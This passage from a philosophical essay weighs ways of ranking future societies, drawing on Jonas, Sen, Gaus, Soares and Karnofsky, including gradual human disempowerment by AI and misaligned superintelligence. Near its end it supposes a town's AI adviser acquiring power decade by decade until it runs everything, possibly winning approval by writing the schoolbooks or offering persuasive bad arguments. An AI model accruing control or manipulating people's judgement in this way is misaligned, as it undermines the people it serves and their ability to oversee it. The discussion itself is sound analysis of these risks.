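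Jonas also used fear to find out what we value. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes his remark that "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". Jonas invented cases to discover new principles, rather than to test principles he already held, as philosophers often do. For this purpose, a dystopia only has to be possible. Someone who recoils from a world of well-fed but powerless people learns that they value having a say, even if that world never exists.

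However, the mere possibility of catastrophe is too weak a reason to forbid an action. People can imagine almost any invention ending the world. It is as easy to imagine a vaccine mutating into a plague that kills everyone as to imagine the vaccine preventing one. Jonas's rule is useful only if people first decide which fears are credible, and for that they need at least rough probabilities.

### Fearing a slow catastrophe

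Gradual disempowerment is close to the kind of danger that worried Jonas most. Dinneen explains that Jonas worried less about nuclear war, because fear for our own lives helps us avoid it. Slow disasters, which build up through growing production and consumption until nobody can stop them, frighten us too little. Jonas thought we had a duty to imagine the people who would suffer from them and to let the thought affect us.

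His rule protects more than survival. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes Jonas as saying that our first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible in the world. Kulveit and colleagues compare absolutely disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Jonas could condemn such a society even if everyone in it were happy. He might not have to condemn relative disempowerment, since a woman who lives on a public income can still be responsible for her children and neighbours.

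Jonas would not rely on Goldstein and Salib's forecast alone. They cite Marx's failed prediction much as optimists cite Malthus's. If democracies fail to respond this time, people may never be able to correct the mistake, so precautions make sense even if the forecast is probably right.

It is harder to say whose action the rule forbids. An accountancy firm that replaces one clerk with a machine doesn't endanger humanity. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* raises a similar problem about natural resources, since humanity can survive one person's outlandish consumption if everyone else uses less. The rule therefore applies better to governments, which can limit the combined effect of such choices. It is clear when a precaution has few drawbacks, such as requiring human officers to approve any use of force against a crowd. It is much less clear about halting AI altogether, which is also dangerous.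 A more capable AI might have stopped a pandemic, and a country that halted alone could become vulnerable to one that didn't.

### When every option is frightening

Surveillance shows the difficulty most clearly. Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that new technologies may make extremely destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to obtain. Suppose that anyone could make a deadly plague in a kitchen, and that only an AI system watching every home on Earth could reliably prevent it. Without the system, one angry person might kill everybody, but rulers could use it to stop every protest before it began, and their tyranny might last for ever.

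Jonas's principle forbids risking either the existence or the essence of humanity. Leaving homes unwatched risks humanity's existence, and watching them risks its essence, so the principle forbids both. Refusing to choose would leave homes unwatched, so the principle forbids that too.

Jonas offers a possible way to break the tie. In another sentence that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he says that "the existence of mankind comes first", because it keeps the possibility of responsibility open. He was also willing to consider a benign tyranny to prevent ecological disaster. The dissertation closes with Jonas's question of whether we may be inhumane so that humans can go on living. Dinneen reads these remarks as attempts to frighten people into changing willingly before force becomes the only option, not as a recommendation of tyranny.

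Putting existence first makes sense if the tyranny might end, since survivors can recover their freedom. It is much less convincing if the tyranny is permanent, because permanent tyranny, like extinction, eliminates the possibility that Jonas wanted to keep open.

To choose, people need estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose that surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% but bring a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the chance of disaster is 16% with surveillance and 10% without it, so people should refuse. If tyranny is half as bad, surveillance carries the equivalent of an 8.5% chance of extinction, so they should accept. They should accept surveillance only if tyranny is less than 60% as bad as extinction, and they can't determine whether it is from Jonas's rule.

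The rule is still a good reason to look for other options. Governments might, for example, control the sale of a few essential ingredients or install ventilation that kills germs. Either might greatly reduce the danger without giving anyone the power to watch every home.

### Ranking futures by estimate

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares made the kind of estimate that Jonas's rule is meant to avoid. Soares compared futures shaped by humans, aliens and *misaligned* AI, meaning a superintelligence that doesn't aim at what we would ideally want. He sorted the possible results into seven classes, from "strong utopia" through "meh" outcomes to "strong dystopia". He called his probabilities rough and unstable, but thought them more informative than words like "likely".

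| Who shapes the future | Soares's judgement |
|---|---|
| Humans with a fully aligned superintelligence | By far the best |
| Humans who never build superintelligence but keep control | Probably good in the end, but worse by orders of magnitude |
| Aliens, whose considered wishes come true | Much better than an empty universe, but probably orders of magnitude worse than humans without superintelligence |
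| Misaligned AI | By default, a wasteland without value |

Soares's low ranking of aliens and AI depends heavily on his view of consciousness. He thinks that intelligence doesn't require it. He imagines a machine that tries random actions and resets time until the universe is full of paperclips. The machine steers the world extremely well without thinking or feeling anything. He put the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only one to two or one to three, and allowed a one in four chance that his reasoning contained a huge mistake. If intelligence always came with consciousness, a universe run by machines would contain conscious beings. It might be much better than he thought or, if the machines suffered, much worse.

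He also assumed that humans without superintelligence would eventually meet aliens who had it. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower us, a 30% chance that AI which had escaped its alien makers' control would, and a 20% chance that we would keep our part of the universe. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humans without superintelligence keep control, 1 if aliens take over and 0 if any misaligned AI does. Never building superintelligence is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.5. If no aliens ever come, it is worth 100.

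The size of the improvement an aligned superintelligence would bring has an even larger effect. The next table shows how likely successful alignment must be for building superintelligence to have the higher expected value, if failure is worth nothing.

| Value of a future with aligned superintelligence | If aliens come | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 0.2% | 1% |
| **200** | 10% | 50% |

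If an aligned superintelligence would make the future a hundred times better, it seems worth building even with a 99% chance of disaster. If it would only double the future's value, the chance of success has to be at least fifty times higher in the world without aliens. Jonas would refuse a bet with a 99% chance of ending humanity, whatever the prize. Soares doesn't recommend taking that bet either. He wants people to delay superintelligence until they know how to align it, and objects only to giving it up forever.

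Part of Soares's ranking is true by definition. One reader complained that he makes "ASI-boosted humans", his name for people with an aligned superintelligence, good by assuming they have solved every problem of aiming the superintelligence at what we would ideally want. The scale also measures futures by what humans would value after careful reflection, so aliens who used their own ideals might well rank themselves above us.

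Gradual disempowerment is hard to place in this comparison. Society could move further from what people wanted even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so there might be no single misaligned machine to blame. People might be comfortable and conscious but have almost no influence. Someone who cares mainly about happiness could call that future "pretty good", while Jonas might call it a dystopia.

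## What it takes to rank one society above another

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure every future against the best one humanity could feasibly reach. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), denies that we need any such reference point to decide which of two societies is better. He argues that identifying a perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies or institutions.

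### Comparing without an ideal

Sen thinks the ideal is unnecessary because a comparison of two things normally depends only on those two things. Being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Sen (2008), in a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, adds that we don't need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. He also compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with one that had insured them all and kept its other problems. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is more just. Likewise, people could campaign against slavery without agreeing on what a perfect society would look like.

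Knowing the ideal isn't enough either, because societies can fall short of it in different ways. One may restrict liberty while another leaves many people poor, and describing a society with neither fault doesn't tell us which is worse. We also can't rank societies by how closely they resemble the ideal. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine.

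In *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), Ingrid Robeyns accepts that the ideal isn't sufficient. Other critics question whether we can do without it. A review in La Vie des idées points out that everyone agrees on how to measure mountains, but the right measure of justice is itself in dispute. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, argues that comparing societies adequately requires first identifying the relevant criteria and combining them, which a theory like Rawls's tries to do. David Wiens, in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, distinguishes a *criterion*, which is a single consideration such as personal liberty, from a *standard*, which specifies which criteria count and how much.

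These critics are right that Sen's comparisons need a standard, but people can have a standard without having a picture of the ideal society. Someone who has decided that liberty matters twice as much as wealth can rank two societies without working out which possible society scores highest. Imagined societies may help people find their standard, as James's lost soul does, but imagining a terrible society can help as much as imagining a perfect one.

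In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defends Rawls's view that reformers need an ideal to aim at, because a change that makes a society more just today may also make a fully just society harder to reach. For reformers who want full justice, which of two imperfect societies leads toward it matters more than which is more just now.

### A landscape of societies

Gerald Gaus developed this comparison into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each possible society is a point on a landscape. Societies with similar institutions lie close together, and more just societies lie higher.

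If the landscape is a single smooth mountain, people who keep making improvements will reach the top without needing to know where it is. If the landscape is so chaotic that a society one small change away from the best may be the worst, knowing where the ideal is doesn't help much either. An ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes, on a landscape that is *rugged*, with several peaks, but still has some order.

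Landscapes become rugged when institutions interact, so that the effect of one law depends on the others. Suppose the families in the dry valley are considering three changes: allowing sales of water, setting up a court to break up monopolies, and posting guards at the sluices. The scores below measure how just each version of the valley would be by some agreed standard.

| Changes adopted | Score | What happens |
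|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Some families steal water at night |
| Guards | 60 | The theft stops |
| Court | 45 | Everyone pays for a court that has nothing to do |
| Sales | 35 | One family corners the water |
| Court and guards | 50 | The theft stops, but the idle court is expensive |
| Sales and guards | 30 | The guards serve the family that owns the water |
| Sales and court | 90 | Families buy the water they need, and nobody corners it |
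| All three | 70 | The guards hold up honest sales |

Suppose the families make one change at a time and accept only improvements. Hiring guards raises the score from 50 to 60. They then stop at this lower peak because adding a court would reduce the score to 50, allowing sales would reduce it to 30, and dismissing the guards would return it to 50.

Hiring guards has also taken them further from a score of 90. They were two changes away, and their best route involved a temporary loss of 5 points. Now they are three changes away, and the best route involves a temporary loss of 10. This is what worries Simmons. The problem would disappear if the changes didn't interact. For example, if sales and the court each always added 20 points and guards always took away 10, any series of improvements would end at 90.

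Families who trusted the whole table could avoid the loss by adopting sales and the court together. But Gaus thinks people have good evidence only about a *neighbourhood* of societies much like their own. The more a society differs from theirs, the less reliably they can judge it, because more of its institutions will interact in ways nobody has observed.

People may therefore face what Gaus calls "the Choice" between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal in another direction. He thinks those who always pursue the ideal ask people to live with injustice now for a society that may not turn out as expected.

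Suppose villages nearby already use guards, so the families are confident about the score of 60. The score of 90 is only a forecast, and if it is wrong, sales and a court would score 30. The families can set up the court now but have to wait ten years to allow sales. Adding up the scores for each of the next fifty years gives these totals:

- **Guards:** 50 × 60 = 3,000
- **Court, then sales, if the forecast is right:** 10 × 45 + 40 × 90 = 4,050
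- **Court, then sales, if the forecast is wrong:** 10 × 45 + 40 × 30 = 1,650

The families should pursue the higher peak only if the forecast is more than about 56% likely to be right. But suppose they could repeal both laws and hire guards after ten bad years of sales. Failure would then yield a total of 450 + 300 + 30 × 60 = 2,550, and the forecast would need only a 30% chance of being right. An uncertain ideal is a much better bet if people can turn back, which is another reason to avoid lock-in.

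Gaus thinks people may sometimes aim for more than the best society close to their own. He expects people with different views of justice to explore different kinds of society and learn from one another, somewhat as Nozick hoped communities would. But they will also disagree about which society is most just. Gaus therefore gives up on having a whole society pursue one ideal, and defends an open society whose rules people with different ideals can all accept.

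### New minds in the neighbourhood

Gaus was writing about human societies. If new kinds of mind joined a society, it would leave its old neighbourhood even if every law stayed the same. One vote per person is among the best-tested rules in politics, but nobody has tested it on citizens who can copy themselves. A society that changed none of its laws could therefore end up somewhere as unfamiliar as a reformer's ideal, and the Choice would no longer include a safe option.

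The number of combinations would also grow. Three yes-or-no questions about the valley give eight possible societies. Adding two more, whether artificial minds may own water and whether they may vote, makes 32. The original scores might change too. A court that can break up one family's monopoly might be helpless against a thousand copies of the same mind that each own a little water and all make the same decisions.

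Some rules drawn from human societies would still apply, depending on why they work. Two beings who trade voluntarily usually both expect to gain, whatever they are made of. The threat of prison works on people because they have one body and a limited life, so it may not deter a mind with a saved copy elsewhere. Before relying on an old rule, people could ask which human traits it depends on.

The pace of change also matters. If one town admitted artificial citizens and others watched for twenty years, people would gradually learn to judge societies of this kind. They would learn much less if the artificial minds changed beyond recognition during that time. AI might also improve people's forecasts, though they would have to know when to trust it. Better forecasts would help people find what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of society from which many very good societies remain reachable.

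### Values without a common scale

A landscape also needs a single height for each society, and Sen doubts that justice always provides one. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each claim is strong when heard alone. A utilitarian will probably favour Anne, an egalitarian Bob and a libertarian Carla. Each child wants the flute for selfish reasons, but the principles they appeal to are impartial, so asking everyone to be fair doesn't settle the dispute.

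This doesn't make all comparisons impossible. Suppose we score three societies for freedom and security:

| Society | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Harbourtown** | 8 | 4 |
| **Hillfort** | 5 | 7 |
| **Mudflat** | 4 | 3 |

Harbourtown and Hillfort are both better than Mudflat on both criteria, so everyone can agree that Mudflat is the worst of the three. Harbourtown is better than Hillfort only if freedom gets more than half the weight. If reasonable people give freedom anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight, they can't agree on which of the two is better. In *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm emphasises that Sen allows for incomplete rankings like this one and wants to eliminate recognisable injustices rather than pursue perfect justice.

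When a ranking is incomplete, a society can end up clearly worse off through a series of changes that each seemed acceptable, a risk that Sen's examples don't show. Suppose the people of Hillfort adopt Harbourtown's institutions, which are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than their own. Later they switch to a society with a freedom score of 5 and a security score of 6. This society is also neither clearly better nor clearly worse than Harbourtown, because it ranks higher if freedom gets less than 40% of the weight and lower if freedom gets more. The people now have the same freedom they started with but less security. To avoid this, they have to compare each new society with the ones they have already left as well as with the one they live in.

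### What readers fill in

Two people who share a standard may still rank societies differently because they picture those societies differently. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky considers a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, eat well, and spend their free time on music, chess and tennis. Nearly every sentence of the summary sounds to Karnofsky like an improvement on life today, yet he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, uniform because it is hard to describe many ways of life at once, and alien because so much has changed.

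A reader can check whether such a reaction depends on a missing detail by adding that detail in two different ways. In one version of the community, members who complain get a hearing and sometimes change the rules, while in the other, their friends stop speaking to them. If the reader judges the two versions differently, the original description left out something that decides the verdict.

Karnofsky also asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias through Positly, an online survey service. He had collected the most appealing ones he could find and written some of his own. None averaged as much as 4 out of 5. The most popular resembled Nozick's framework. People in it may do anything that doesn't interfere with others, buy and sell what they like, and choose their children's education. Technology makes everything affordable, and everyone is happy and has close friends. Karnofsky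 was surprised that it won, because most respondents were on the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

The result is weaker evidence for freedom than it seems, because the winning description also includes wealth, happiness and friendship. A version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment came third, which suggests that freedom was only part of the appeal.

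Averages can also hide disagreement. A utopia that five-eighths of respondents rated 5 and the rest rated 1 would average 3.5, the same as one that half rated 3 and half rated 4. The first would suit Nozick's framework, since those who loved it could live there and the others could stay away, while nobody would have much reason to move to the second.

Respondents rated single features much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports average ratings of at least 4.5 for the absence of hunger, violent conflict, and discrimination by race or gender. This fits Sen's view that people can agree on removing an evil without agreeing on an ideal. But "no one goes hungry" doesn't specify what people had to give up to end hunger, so respondents could imagine that they gave up nothing, which reformers can rarely promise.

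### Judges who change along with their society

Ranking societies is also difficult because people's standards change as their society does. Karnofsky thinks that much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through all the changes one at a time might be comfortable with them. In *Eutopia is Scary*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even a successful future would shock us if we arrived without time to adapt. The past can also shock us, as when we learn that some people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment.

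Our discomfort with an imagined future is therefore weak evidence against it, but our descendants' comfort would also be weak evidence in its favour, because people can get used to bad changes as well as good ones. Suppose a town gives its AI adviser one new power every ten years, each time with most residents' approval. After a century the adviser runs everything and the residents are content, but the people who gave it the first power would have been appalled. If we apply an internal standard, we reach opposite verdicts depending on whether we ask the first generation or the last.

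One way to choose between them is to find out why people changed their minds. Many people turned against slavery after learning what it did to the enslaved, and they could have presented those facts to their grandparents. If the townspeople changed their minds because the adviser had prevented several floods, they could explain this to the first generation too. If they changed their minds because the adviser wrote the schoolbooks, their approval counts for much less. This test isn't conclusive, since a persuasive adviser could give its supporters bad arguments that sound good. It also doesn't apply to harmless changes of taste, which need no reason.

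### Testing societies in simulation

Simulations might let people explore societies very different from their own without having to live in them. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) proposes testing radical democratic institutions on simulated people before trying them on real ones. Oswald focuses on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people learn about an issue and deliberate on it, and on firms run democratically by their workers. Both already exist on a small scale, so researchers can check their models against actual cases.

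A simulated assembly would cover how members are selected, which issues they consider and what they decide. Most real assemblies only advise governments, but simulated ones could have the power to decide. Simulated democratic firms would compete with conventional ones in a changing economy, which would show under what conditions they survived. Older mathematical models often assume that people settle into a stable pattern. In Oswald's simulations, people could learn from experience, influence their friends or, with the help of language models, argue with one another.

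*Artificial Utopia* sets out a research programme and doesn't report the results of such tests. Oswald thinks that matching simulations to real behaviour is perhaps the greatest methodological challenge. Language models learn from texts written in particular societies, so it is unclear whether they can represent people whose values change under a new institution. Modelling methods also carry assumptions from their original uses. Much of game theory, for example, developed through the study of conflict. More complicated models may not help, because each added detail could also be wrong.

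Simulations are most useful for discovering how an institution could fail. If programmers assume that the valley's judges are honest, a simulated court will probably work well, but mostly because of that assumption. If the court collapses under almost every plausible assumption about judges, families and rainfall, people have a good reason not to set it up. Simulations can therefore extend Gaus's neighbourhood a little, mainly by identifying societies to avoid. Like the inspections of Harbour, such tests would be cruel if the simulated people could suffer.

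### Unlikely ideals and present injustice

David Estlund defends idealistic political philosophy in his book *Utopophobia* and in a 2020 reply to critics. He argues that improbability alone does not refute an ideal, although people often dismiss imagined societies because they will never exist. A miser who can easily repay a debt still owes the money even if he is certain not to pay. Likewise, justice may require people to do things they can do but almost certainly won't.

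It doesn't follow that people should try to build the ideal society. Estlund distinguishes everything people ought to do from what they ought to do given that they will fail to do some of it. The families in the valley ought to set up a court and not bribe the judges. But if they are certain to bribe the judges, the court may only make things worse, and they should hire guards instead. So how likely people are to behave well affects which reforms they should attempt, but not what justice requires. Estlund's argument covers only things people are able to do, so it doesn't defend an impossible ideal, such as a society in which everyone is the most admired poet.

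Critics also object that even a correct ideal may distract people from present injustice. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Sand (2024), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, answers this and related charges against technological utopias, such as those in which people escape death or live in virtual worlds. Sand argues that these utopias are worth studying because theories of justice tend to take for granted facts such as scarcity, death, limited altruism and limited knowledge. If we imagine a society in which technology has removed one of these, we can ask whether a principle of justice depends on it, as Hume did by imagining abundance.

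Sand's defence of utopias is modest. He admits that many technological utopias are uninspired or badly motivated, but replies that this doesn't discredit utopian thinking, just as reading is worthwhile even though some books are a waste of time. He doesn't treat utopias as prophecies or as instructions for governing. He accepts that scholars should study other things too, and that more realistic scenarios may be at least as important for practical decisions. Like Gaus, he recognises that moving closer to a utopia can leave a society worse off.

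Sand also concedes to critics that some such utopias ignore society and expect machines to solve everything, but he says others explore how technology, institutions and individual behaviour affect one another. Political philosophers usually argue about whether justice depends on institutions or on how individuals behave, and Sand thinks technology belongs in that argument too. A vaccine, for instance, can reduce an inequality in health that neither kinder neighbours nor better laws could have removed.

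These replies show that technological utopias can be worth some attention, but they don't show how much. A scholar who spends a year on the rights of digital minds could instead spend it on prison reform, which would help people who are suffering now. Studying digital minds is easier to justify if they may arrive soon, because legislators would then have little time to work out what to do about them.
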